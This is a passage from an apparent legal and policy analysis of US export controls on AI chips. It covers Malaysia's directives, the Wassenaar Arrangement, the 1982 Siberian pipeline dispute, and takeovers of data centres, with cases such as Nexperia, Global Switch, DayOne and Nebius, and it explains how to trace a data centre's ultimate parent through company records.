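| Malaysia | In a separate directive since July 2025 | Suspected end use of goods leaving or passing through | No, but it plans to require disclosure | No, but it is collecting customer data |

Some entries in the second column are uncertain. Japan's trade ministry proposed adding advanced chips to its list in January 2025, and Taiwan and Singapore usually follow the EU after a delay. This uncertainty does not affect the fourth column, which would stay the same even if all eight jurisdictions listed the H100 with identical wording.

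Singapore's government said in 2025 that it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expected companies in Singapore to take them into account where they applied. This expectation is not a legal duty, so a Chinese-owned company there that ignored the headquarters rule would go against it without necessarily breaking Singaporean export law.

### Malaysia's attempt to find out who has the chips

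Malaysia has gone further than most of the others, under heavy American pressure, and its experience shows how little a host government may know.

On 14 July 2025 the Malaysian trade ministry issued a directive on AI chips under its Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reported that it required permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of powerful American AI chips, while the ministry considered adding them to its main control list. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), read the directive more narrowly, as requiring 30 days' notice only from someone who knows or believes that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. On that reading, a trader who planned to send H100s to a Chinese shopping site would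 not have to give notice.

The directive is also broader than the ministry's announcement in that it covers AI chips from any country. A company that deliberately breaks the rule can face a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (roughly 5 million US dollars at recent exchange rates), and one that breaks it unknowingly can face up to half that.

None of this applies to chips that stay in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. US officials are investigating whether Chinese users obtained Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Johari said that if such companies bought the chips for their own data centres, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). His government took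 a firmer line within a week, when CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the company.

Johari's proposed remedy would require data centres to disclose who operates them, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by then, of which 55 were running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The disclosure requirement would apply only to chips that are subject to US export controls, so Malaysia is in effect using the American list. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers and that the government expected to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

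The Jakarta Post also quotes an analyst, Royce Tan, who says the ministry knows so little because operators never had to disclose their customers and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Many operators run *colocation* sites, where they supply the building and power and tenants bring their own machines, so they may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

On 1 December, Johari told Parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The request makes sense because the new monthly reports and licence applications should soon give BIS a better record of new chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian customs service has, unless the two governments share that record.

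The planned Malaysian law would be a disclosure law. It might reveal that a data centre in Johor belongs to a company in Shenzhen, but nothing ministers have announced would make that ownership illegal.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can and can't do

Countries could in theory agree on a common approach through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and nearly all of the EU. China is not a member. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members either, but they base much of their control lists on its work.

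Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods to control and write them into their own laws, so an export lawyer in Seoul can usually follow a British control list. But each member decides whether to license a particular sale. Wassenaar cannot block a shipment and has no common policy on who may buy an AI chip.

The Wassenaar Arrangement also works by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the items Russia has blocked include advanced computing circuits. The EU got around this through its member states, all of which had separately accepted commitments to control additional items by 23 May 2025. The Commission added those items to the common list that autumn. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes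 them as responses to risks on which the international regimes could not agree unanimously. Britain has adopted the same entries, which suggests that like-minded countries can manage without Wassenaar, at least in deciding what to list.

Wassenaar's lists define goods by technical measurements that an engineer can check from a data sheet, such as speed or operating temperature, so they don't settle questions about a buyer's ownership. If Russia had left and the other members had agreed on an entry for AI chips, they would have had a common definition of chips such as the H100. They would still have had to decide separately whether a Chinese-owned company in Dublin could buy one, and under most members' present laws that question would not have come up.

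### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Allied countries' laws don't consider who owns a data centre, so the only rule that covers ownership of a data centre in Rotterdam is American. Europeans have objected before to the United States applying its laws in Europe.

In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe, in response to martial law in Poland, for which it blamed the Soviet Union. The United States already restricted its own exports of oil and gas equipment. It extended these restrictions to foreign companies that American companies owned or controlled, and to foreign companies making equipment with American technology under licence. In Washington's view, a Texan company's French subsidiary could no longer lawfully ship French-made compressors to the Soviet Union.

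The European Community, the EU's predecessor, protested that this violated international law. France ordered the French subsidiary to deliver, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the American ban.

The dispute also reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union (Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*). Sensor refused to deliver them because of the embargo, and the French company sued. On 17 September 1982 the court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

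The abstract of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021) lists the possible justifications that the court considered under international law. It rejected each of them:

- *Nationality.* A state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. But Sensor was incorporated and based in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated such a company as Dutch, whoever its shareholders were.
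- *Protection.* A state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or similar vital interests. The court didn't think that a foreign policy aim, in this case punishing the Soviet Union over Poland, was enough.
- *Effects.* A state may sometimes regulate conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects at home. The court could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had such effects in the United States.

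Reagan lifted the extended restrictions in November 1982, less than five months after imposing them.

### Does the objection apply to a claim on the chip?

The first part of the judgment hardly applies to AI chips. In 1982, Washington told Sensor what to do because its parent was American. BIS bases its claim on the H100, which it regulates wherever the chip goes. It doesn't claim that the Dutch operator in Rotterdam is American, and the operator would be free to rent out Chinese-made chips to anyone it liked. A Chinese parent is a reason for BIS to refuse the chip, but BIS doesn't use it as a basis for authority over the company.

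The court's reasoning on protection is also easier to rebut today, because the United States presents its chip controls as protecting national security, including by limiting China's ability to build weapons. A Dutch judge might doubt that a particular Chinese shopping site was a threat, but would have more trouble dismissing the controls' overall purpose as mere foreign policy.

Besides complaining about subsidiaries in 1982, the European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state can't acquire authority over a foreign company merely because the company has American technology. This objection does carry over, because it was aimed at rules on licensed technology that resemble today's foreign direct product rule. It fits the H100 rather well, since the chip is made in Taiwan and may never have been in the United States. An opponent could also quote the court's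 point about non-American goods.

The strength of the objection probably depends on the transaction. It is weakest for new chips, because Nvidia and its suppliers choose to do business under American law and a buyer that dislikes the conditions can buy something else. It is strongest when an operator in Rotterdam already owns its chips and wants to sign a new tenant, because BIS is then asking a company in the Netherlands to get American permission for a contract about chips that will stay where they are. An American court might also have doubts about that part of the November 2026 rule, for the separate reasons discussed earlier.

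Suppose the operator refuses to let a Chinese tenant use 800 H100s because there is no BIS licence, and the tenant sues in the Netherlands under a contract governed by Dutch law. EU rules on contracts let a court apply certain mandatory laws of its own country or of the country where the contract is to be performed, and here both are the Netherlands. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nikiforidis* (2016) that judges may not apply other countries' mandatory laws as law, but may take them into account as facts if the law governing the contract allows it. The Dutch court could therefore decide that the EAR didn't bind the operator, but still accept that the threat of losing its chip supply was a good reason not to perform. A careful operator would make the contract conditional on US export approval.

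The EU's 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but it applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. The annex does not include the chip controls, so an operator in Rotterdam can obey BIS without breaking EU law.

Most operators will obey US rules because they want more chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes Johari as saying in November 2026 that anyone who wanted an American chip had to follow American rules: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip". He was treating US law almost as a condition of sale. This avoids the argument of 1982, because a customer can accept a condition without conceding that the seller's government has jurisdiction.

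### Promises to align with the United States

Washington would still prefer allies to adopt their own controls, and it has used its claim on foreign-made goods to bargain for them. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which were expected to announce related controls in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Both countries could already control exports of the tools made in their factories, but neither has a comparable law on data centre ownership that it could offer in a similar bargain.

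Several later promises concern AI chips more directly. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". That phrase refers to places, so it doesn't cover a Chinese-owned data centre in Rotterdam, and the statement doesn't say whether European governments should treat such a data centre as though it were in a destination of concern.

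Malaysia made a broader commitment in a trade agreement signed in October 2025. It undertook to align itself with all the unilateral export controls that the United States had in force, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. Read literally, that includes the headquarters rule. The agreement's provision on companies that third countries own or control deals with unfair trade practices, such as selling goods to the United States below market price. It has no similar provision on who may own an AI chip in Malaysia. The agreement can't have changed much in practice by November 2026, when the trade minister couldn't think of a law to use against a company that bought chips for its own data centre.

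The closest allied countries have come to a shared statement on ownership is the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, in which the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and others agreed to cooperate on AI supply chains. Its aims include protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. This wording could cover a data centre's parent company, under "control", as well as its tenants, under "access". But the declaration isn't binding, and each government can decide for itself what counts as undue.

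Governments can also act against named companies without passing a general law. After the United States blacklisted several companies in the region in November 2026, Malaysia pledged to tell its data centres not to host them, lease space to them or provide them with services (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Unlike Malaysia's export directive, that instruction would apply to machines that never leave the country, whether a company rents or owns them. But it would cover only listed companies, so Malaysian law would still allow an unlisted Chinese parent to use its Malaysian subsidiary as before.

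## What happens when the owner changes after the chips are installed?

A hypothetical Dutch company with a Norwegian parent bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for a data centre in Rotterdam and rents them to European hospitals. Its supplier needed no licence. In March 2027, a company in Shenzhen buys all the shares in the Dutch company, which still owns the chips and still rents them to the hospitals. If the Shenzhen company had owned the Dutch company in 2025, the supplier would have needed a licence and almost certainly wouldn't have got one.

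The headquarters rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). The chips don't cross a border when the shares are sold, so the rule applies to the takeover only if the share sale counts as a transfer (in-country).

### Is a sale of shares a transfer?

A transfer (in-country) requires a new end use or a new end user, and BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so the sale does not change the end user in Rotterdam, whether that is the Dutch company or the hospitals. On an ordinary reading, the sale is not a transfer and needs no licence.

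BIS has written a broader rule for at least one product. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which introduced the current definition of a transfer, counts some changes in the "registration, control, or ownership" of a spacecraft as exports. An American owner can therefore export a satellite by selling it to a Chinese national while it stays in orbit. BIS has no such provision for chips, and even the spacecraft provision concerns a sale of the satellite, not of the company that owns it.

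American arms makers and exporters must register with the State Department, which controls arms exports, and must give it 60 days' notice before selling ownership or control of the business to a foreign person. The EAR have no general requirement like this.

BIS could argue that a new parent company is a material change. It used that term in 2016 to explain why a change of end use counts as a transfer, reasoning that officials approve a licence for the use described to them and might have refused it for a different one. The same reasoning could apply to a different owner. But the definition of a transfer mentions only end use and end user, and the Rotterdam chips never had a licence.

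BIS has a better argument if the Dutch company is an AI developer that trains its own models on the chips. After the takeover, the developer has a covered parent instead of a Norwegian one, and its 15.8 million TPP is above the 12 million threshold in § 744.24. Since BIS treats a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one as a transfer, the sale of shares might itself require a licence. The developer would reply that the same staff are training the same models, so the end use hasn't changed. That reply seems to fit the definition better, but a careful buyer would ask BIS before completing the deal. The argument is much weaker for the company that serves hospitals, because its computing power goes to European customers.

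If the supplier learns before delivery that the Shenzhen company has signed an agreement to buy the customer, the supplier can't safely treat the customer as Norwegian-owned.

A similar problem could arise in Malaysia under the exclusion for American-owned data centres. If an American parent sells its Malaysian company a year after the chips arrive, the sale of shares doesn't seem to be a transfer there either. The EAR also prohibit transactions intended to evade the rules, so a plan to import chips under American ownership and then sell the company to a Chinese buyer would be illegal. BIS would have to prove intent, which would be hard if the American parent had run the business normally for several years.

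### Selling the chips themselves

A sale of hardware is usually easier to classify. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), a US-origin item remains subject to the EAR however many times its owners sell it. If the Dutch company sells its H100s to a Chinese-owned company in the same city for the buyer's own use, the end user changes and the seller needs a licence.

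BIS has penalised companies for deliveries within a single country. LexBlog describes a case against Exyte, a builder of high-tech factories, whose Chinese business supplied goods within China to a company on the Entity List. BIS attributed this to poor controls over local purchases and deliveries by distributors. LexBlog suggests that many large companies have the same weakness.

It is harder to say whether the headquarters rule covers a sale and leaseback, a common way of raising money in which the Dutch company would sell the chips to a Chinese leasing company and immediately rent them back. BIS reads the rule as covering a purchaser with a covered parent, but the rule applies only to an export, reexport or transfer. Under the 2016 definition, a sale and leaseback may be none of these, because the chips would have a new owner but the same user.

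The table compares five changes to the Rotterdam data centre, starting each time with 1,000 lawfully supplied H100s that serve the hospitals.

| What happens | What changes under the EAR? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The Shenzhen company buys the Dutch company's shares | Apparently nothing | Apparently not |
| A Chinese-owned Dutch company buys the chips and uses them | The end user | Yes, under § 744.23 |
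| A Chinese leasing company buys the chips and leases them back | The owner, but not the user | Unclear |
| The Shenzhen company buys the shares, then uses 800 chips itself | The end use, and probably the end user | Yes, under § 744.24 |
| The Shenzhen company buys the shares, then sends the chips to Marseille | The country, which makes it a reexport | Yes, under § 744.23 |

A buyer of shares therefore gets the existing chips but has trouble adding to them. The Dutch company would need a licence to add another rack, or even to replace a failed H100. This matters a great deal to a company that expects to buy new chips every year or two, but less to one that wants a large data centre now and can do without upgrades.

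A buyer can also inherit liability for past violations. ACC Docket's *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues* describes a case in which the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich paid $1.76 million over violations at a business it had acquired. Liability depended partly on whether the buyer had kept the same employees, products and business name. A Chinese owner therefore can't be sure that moving the data centre into a new company would remove liability for an unlicensed purchase.

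### Investment screening

Governments can review a takeover under investment screening laws, which let them block a purchase or attach conditions to it. These laws address the change of owner, whether or not the chips move. But each country decides which businesses to cover, and many data centres fall outside mandatory screening.

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* requires a buyer, British or foreign, to get approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors. One of the sectors is data infrastructure, but the original definition mainly covered companies that served certain public bodies or ran important internet connection points. In July 2025, the government proposed adding data centres that companies run for outside customers.

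The government can also call in a deal that the buyer didn't have to notify, including one that gives the buyer only "material influence" over a company. It can review purchases of equipment too. If a Chinese leasing company bought 1,000 H100s in Manchester and leased them back, ministers could examine the sale without deciding whether it was a transfer under American law.

The EU leaves the final decision on each investment to the member states. Its 2019 screening regulation set up a system for sharing information but didn't require every country to have a screening law. It also didn't fully cover foreign investors who bought through a company inside the EU. Hungary, for example, blocked the purchase of a gravel quarry by a Hungarian company owned through companies in Germany, Luxembourg and Bermuda. In *Xella* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the regulation didn't cover the purchase,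 because the buyer was an EU company, and that EU rules on freedom of establishment didn't allow Hungary to block it.

An Irish company with a parent in Shenzhen could have made a similar argument about a Dutch data centre. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that covers EU buyers controlled by non-EU investors. It also requires every member state to screen investments in certain sectors, including AI and critical digital infrastructure. The regulation will not apply until 18 months after it enters into force, so national laws still decide most cases.

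A 2020 Dutch telecommunications law already requires notification when a buyer acquires control of some types of data centre with a capacity of more than 50 megawatts. Holding 30% of the votes counts as control. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 1.5 megawatts, so a data centre of one of these types could hold about 33,000 H100s, or some 520 million TPP, before its sale required notification. That is more than 40 times the American threshold for remote access.

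Australia and Japan have lower ownership thresholds. The table gives the main provisions, with Japan's as they stood after its 2020 reform.

| Law | Usual ownership threshold | Must a data centre's buyer notify? | Can the government reopen a completed purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Security and Investment Act | More than 25% for notification; "material influence" for review | Only in some cases, under the 2021 definition | Yes, generally for five years; longer if the buyer skipped a required notification |
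| EU revised screening regulation | No common percentage | Depends on national law, with critical digital infrastructure in the required minimum | Depends on national law; the Commission proposed a minimum of 15 months for deals without prior approval |
| Australian Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act | Usually 10% | Yes, if it mainly handles important data for governments or critical infrastructure | Yes, for up to ten years if the buyer didn't notify a purchase made since 2021 |
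| Japanese Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 1% of a listed company; any shares in an unlisted one | Often, because the law covers data-processing services; passive investors may be exempt | Mainly if the buyer skipped a required notification or broke its conditions |

Japan's 1% threshold, which looks the strictest, applies to purchases of shares in Japanese companies. If a Chinese company bought the Dutch parent of a Japanese data centre operator, the operator's own shares wouldn't be sold. The 2020 version of the law generally didn't cover such a purchase. The British and Australian laws can apply to a takeover further up the chain of ownership.

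### Global Switch: a customer leaves

Global Switch, a London-based owner of data centres in Europe and Asia, also had large sites in Sydney, where Australia's Defence Department was a tenant. In December 2016, the group's British owners sold 49% of it to a mainly Chinese consortium for £2.4 billion. They sold the rest in stages by 2019.

Defence announced in 2017 that it would leave when its lease ended in 2020, but extended the lease because moving took longer than planned. In June 2024, seven and a half years after the first sale, it removed Global Switch as a provider on national security grounds, according to Outlook India, citing a CBS News investigation. In October 2024, the Australian investment company HMC Capital agreed to buy Global Switch's Australian business for about A$1.9 billion.

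The Defence Department left as a customer, so it didn't need an export rule or a screening order. Other tenants could have stayed with the same Chinese-owned landlord. The British and Australian powers to call in old deals couldn't have undone the original purchases either, because the British power goes back only to November 2020 and the Australian one to January 2021.

Global Switch also supplied mostly space and electricity, and its tenants brought their own computers, so the sale of the group didn't give the Chinese investors ownership of the tenants' chips. A government would still have reason to worry about who controlled the building, because staff with physical access to a server can interfere with it or cut its power. Export controls on chips do little about that risk.

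### Nexperia: a government takes over decisions

Nexperia is the best recent example of a European government intervening in a company that already had a Chinese owner, although it makes simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI processors. Shanghai-listed Wingtech took control of Nexperia in 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

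The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. The order let him stop the company from moving its assets or technology abroad, while normal production continued. On 1 October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. The court later put almost all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

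Karremans said he had acted because of serious problems with Nexperia's management, and denied that the United States had pressed him. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Zhang would probably have to leave his post if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the coming restrictions. The minister may have had good reasons of his own, but the American rule made the question more urgent.

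He probably chose the 1952 law because it applied regardless of the date of the purchase. The Netherlands' general investment screening law, which took effect in 2023, could reopen some deals made since September 2020, but Wingtech had gained control before then.

The Dutch measures took away much of Wingtech's control over Nexperia, but Wingtech still owned the company. The Affiliates Rule depends only on share ownership, so the measures didn't exempt Nexperia from it.

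China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon ran short. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, although the court's measures stayed in place. A Dutch data centre would probably give China less to retaliate with, because its product doesn't need to be finished in China. But China could still restrict other exports, as it did with rare earths.

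Britain made Nexperia give up a completed purchase. In July 2021, Nexperia raised its stake in a chip factory in Newport, Wales, from 14% to 100%. The National Security and Investment Act took effect six months later, but ministers could use it on deals completed since November 2020. In November 2022, they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory, and the American company Vishay bought it in 2024 for $177 million. Ministers could use the same power to undo the purchase of a British data centre, but by then the buyer might have had access to its chips for two or three years.

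### DayOne and Nebius: has the parent really moved?

A company can also escape the headquarters rule by changing its ultimate parent. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a data centre company based in Shanghai. In 2024, the business sold new shares to outside investors, including SoftBank's Vision Fund and the American financier Ken Griffin. By the end of the year, GDS's stake had fallen to 35.6%, and GDS stopped including the business in its consolidated accounts. The business took the name DayOne in January 2025 and is headquartered in Singapore. It has since announced a large data centre in Finland.

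The sale of shares may have made a difference under the EAR, though the new name did not. While GDS owned the company outright, its parent was in Shanghai. After the sale, GDS no longer had a majority, and its accounts implied that it no longer had control. DayOne could reasonably argue that it had become its own ultimate parent, with a head office in Singapore.

BIS might still look at how much influence GDS had kept. A holder of 35.6% can have a great deal of influence if the other investors each hold a small stake or rarely vote, but considerably less if they are large funds with their own directors. The identity of the new investors is therefore useful evidence, as are the agreements on who appoints the board and who can veto major decisions. A supplier can't work out those terms from the percentage. DayOne seems to have separated substantially from GDS, its former parent, but the break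 was not complete.

Nebius separated more completely from its Russian business. It was formerly Yandex N.V., the Dutch holding company for Yandex, Russia's largest internet search company. In July 2024, it completed the sale of its Russian operations, which had brought in about 95% of its revenue, to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion in cash and shares. It kept several international businesses, including a data centre in Finland, and renamed itself Nebius Group the following month. It is now based in Amsterdam and rents out AI computing power.

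The holding company was registered in the Netherlands both before and after the sale, so its registered seat did not show what had changed. Before the sale, an investigator could have argued that the group's real headquarters were in Moscow, where most of the business was. That argument became very difficult once the Russian business, with its managers, staff and customers, had a different owner. Nvidia was satisfied enough to join a $700 million investment in Nebius in December 2024.

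GDS kept its Chinese business and gave up control of its international one, now called DayOne, while Yandex N.V., now called Nebius, sold its Russian business and kept the international one. In both cases, outside investors paid substantial sums, which makes it less likely that the separation was only nominal.

A weaker restructuring could exploit uncertainty about how the headquarters rule treats individual owners. The Shenzhen company could transfer its Rotterdam subsidiary to the company's founder, who could hire managers in Amsterdam and keep instructing them from Shenzhen. BIS could argue that the founder's office in Shenzhen was the real headquarters.

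### What a regulator can ask for

The simplest safeguard is to require notice of a change in ownership. BIS approves some companies, called *validated end users*, in advance to receive certain goods without separate licences. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations required them to report any material change promptly, which would naturally include a new parent. The data centre version of the validated end user programme, which BIS abolished in November 2026, also required some companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile. The monthly reports on shipments to Malaysia and the other four countries record the parent at the time of shipment, but a later sale of the data centre doesn't trigger a new report.

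BIS can ask for more when a shipment needs a licence. Its standard first condition, set out in the 2016 rule, prohibits an unauthorised transfer of the licensed items, but the definition of a transfer probably doesn't cover a sale of shares. A more useful condition for a data centre in Malaysia would require the operator to tell BIS before its ultimate parent changed, and to get permission if the new parent was covered. BIS's January 2026 policy on chips for China already requires applicants to list certain remote users by ultimate parent.

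Most shipments to France or the Netherlands need no licence, so BIS has nothing to attach such a condition to. If it learned of the takeover and saw a risk of prohibited use, it could send the operator a letter requiring a licence for future shipments. A supplier's sales contract could also require the buyer to report a change of control, but the supplier would have to enforce it.

Before allowing a takeover, a screening authority can negotiate binding promises from the buyer, called *undertakings*. In Rotterdam, it could require independent Dutch directors, keep the Shenzhen company's staff off the system that allocates computing power, and limit the TPP available to covered customers. It could also require approval before the owner sold or moved the chips. These terms would limit the new owner's power over the data centre, which the EAR largely do not regulate until the chips or their users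 change.

The authority would have to check undertakings for as long as the chips are useful, comparing the operator's customer records with the computing power the machines actually supplied. It would usually get both sets of figures from the company it was checking. An independent auditor with direct access to the data centre's systems could make false records harder to sustain, but would still need to find out who was behind each customer account.

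## What evidence shows who ultimately owns a data centre?

A supplier or regulator usually has to work out a data centre's ultimate parent from records that governments collect for other reasons, such as protecting investors or catching money launderers. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. *Find the company that holds the chips.* Its name may not appear anywhere on the building. Invoices, delivery notes and warranty registrations link serial numbers to a buyer. If a British company borrows against its servers, the lender normally registers its claim at Companies House, the UK companies register, and American lenders file similar notices with state governments. Write down the company's registration number, because a company can change its name in a day but keeps its number.
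2. *Find its shareholders.* Record how many shares and votes each one has, and ask whether any of them is a *nominee*, who holds shares on someone else's behalf.
3. *Climb.* Repeat the search for every shareholder that is itself a company, until no company stands above. The top company may have thousands of shareholders, or its only owner may be one person or a government.
4. *Establish where the top company is run from.* Companies listed in the United States print the address of their "principal executive offices" on the front of their annual reports. For an unlisted company, find out where the senior managers live and work.
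5. *Look for control that the shares don't show,* such as a right to appoint directors, a loan with strings attached, or managers who also work for another company.

Every document in the chain needs a date. An investigator who combines a 2024 annual report with a 2026 share register may describe an ownership structure that never existed.

The fifth step takes the most judgement. British companies have to make the same assessment when they report who controls them. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) is a useful checklist, although it doesn't bind BIS. Someone who alone can veto the business plan or the appointment of most directors probably has significant influence or control. So does an outsider whom the board regularly consults and whose views affect its decisions. A veto over winding up the company normally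 only protects a minority investor. A customer, lender or supplier doesn't have control just because of that role, but several ties to the same person can together amount to control.

A Shenzhen company does not become a data centre's parent company by lending it the money for its chips, guaranteeing its electricity contract or renting most of its capacity. An investigator who finds all three should still ask for the loan agreement, because lenders sometimes get the right to appoint directors or take over the borrower's shares.

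### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | Who files it | Who checks it | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | That the company exists, who its directors are and, in some countries, who holds its shares | The company or its agent | The registrar, often only for completeness | Shareholders, in many countries; private agreements |
| Beneficial ownership register | Which individuals own or control the company | The company | The registrar, and banks that notice errors | The companies in between |
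| Stock-exchange filings | Large shareholders, subsidiaries, major loans and guarantees | The listed company and its large shareholders | The exchange and the securities regulator | Deals too small to matter to investors |
| Audited group accounts | Which companies the parent controls | The parent | An independent auditor | Changes since the end of the financial year |
| Parent data attached to a Legal Entity Identifier | Which company includes this one in its accounts | The company | The organisation that issues the identifier | Individual owners |
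| Customs and shipment records | Who sent goods to whom, when, and at what declared value | The importer, exporter or carrier | Customs officers, who inspect a sample | The recipient's owner; the model of chip |
| Property and planning files | Who owns or leases the site, and how big the project is | The buyer or developer | The land registry or planning authority | Who owns the machines inside |
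| Court papers | Contracts, emails and bank records | The parties or prosecutors | The other side, then a judge or jury | Anything that nobody went to court about |

Group accounts are usually the best single source, because the parent must decide which companies it controls and an auditor must review the decision. International accounting standards also require a subsidiary to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party in the notes to its own accounts. If the parent lists the subsidiary and the subsidiary names the parent, the two documents support each other. But both sets of auditors depend on managers to disclose side agreements.

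A *Legal Entity Identifier* (LEI) is a 20-character code that companies need for many financial transactions. Anyone can look one up for free. The record gives a company's registered and headquarters addresses, so it can show that a Cayman company is run from Shenzhen. It should also identify the company's parents. Dun (2017), in a presentation for GLEIF, the foundation that manages the system, defined the ultimate parent as the highest company that prepares group accounts including the subsidiary. For the Irish leasing company in the earlier example, that would normally be its 40% shareholder in Shenzhen or a parent above it.

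Many chip owners may have no legal entity identifier (LEI), and those that do can leave out their parent company. According to GLEIF's *Level 2 Data*, a company may do this if it has no parent, if its parent has no LEI, or if it opts out for exceptional reasons. A completed entry may also be out of date, since GLEIF includes lapsed parent records when it measures data completeness.

Trade records are better for following hardware than for finding owners. The New York Times used them, mainly from Malaysia and Indonesia, to follow servers into China. The records listed each server's price but didn't describe its chips in detail, so the evidence that these were AI servers was that their prices matched those of AI servers. The EU doesn't publish customs records by company, so the public would have even less information about a shipment to Rotterdam.

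Planning files may reveal a data centre's electricity supply, and so roughly how many chips it could hold, but the applicant is often a developer that will never own the chips. Court papers can contain the private contracts that every other record lacks. But an indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors often don't name companies they haven't charged. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes a smuggling indictment that doesn't name the server manufacturer.

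### Why an accurate register can miss the parent

A *beneficial owner* is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company. Governments set up registers of beneficial owners mainly to fight money laundering, so they want a person's name. But the headquarters rule depends on where a company is run from, so a register can be accurate and still not reveal a covered parent.

Suppose a Shenzhen-based company, listed in Hong Kong and with no controlling shareholder, owns all of a data centre company in Manchester. British companies must report anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares, directly or indirectly. But under the UK government's *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), the Manchester company can't enter an overseas parent on the register unless the parent's voting shares trade on certain markets in the UK, the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States,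 Japan or Israel. Markets in Hong Kong and Singapore don't qualify.

The Manchester company must instead check whether anybody holds a majority stake in the parent. Nobody does, so it correctly reports that it has no person with significant control, and that statement shows no link to Shenzhen. The parent's name should still appear in the shareholder information that the Manchester company files, and in the notes to its accounts if they are detailed enough.

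EU registers have a similar gap. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that under the EU's new rules, a company that can't identify a beneficial owner must say so and give details of its senior managers. If the Manchester company were in Rotterdam, its entry could name only Dutch employees.

British and EU registers can also differ on who owns the same company. Suppose a businesswoman in Shanghai owns 45% of an unlisted Cayman company, which owns all of a data centre company. In Britain, she doesn't count as an indirect owner unless she has a majority of the Cayman company's votes or dominates it in some other way. Under the EU rules that apply from July 2027, the data centre company must report her because her indirect stake is 45% × 100% = 45%, above the 25% threshold.

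### Who can see the records in 2026

Britain has the most open system of the five jurisdictions compared here. Anyone can search Companies House for free, including its register of people with significant control. Since 18 November 2025, the government has been phasing in identity checks on directors and people with significant control. A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026).

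These checks make it harder to register a fictitious director. They don't show whether someone who passes them owns the shares or is lending their name to somebody else. They also don't yet cover the officers of companies listed on the register as controllers. Penalties have been small so far, with the first three directors convicted of acting without verification fined between £80 and £307.

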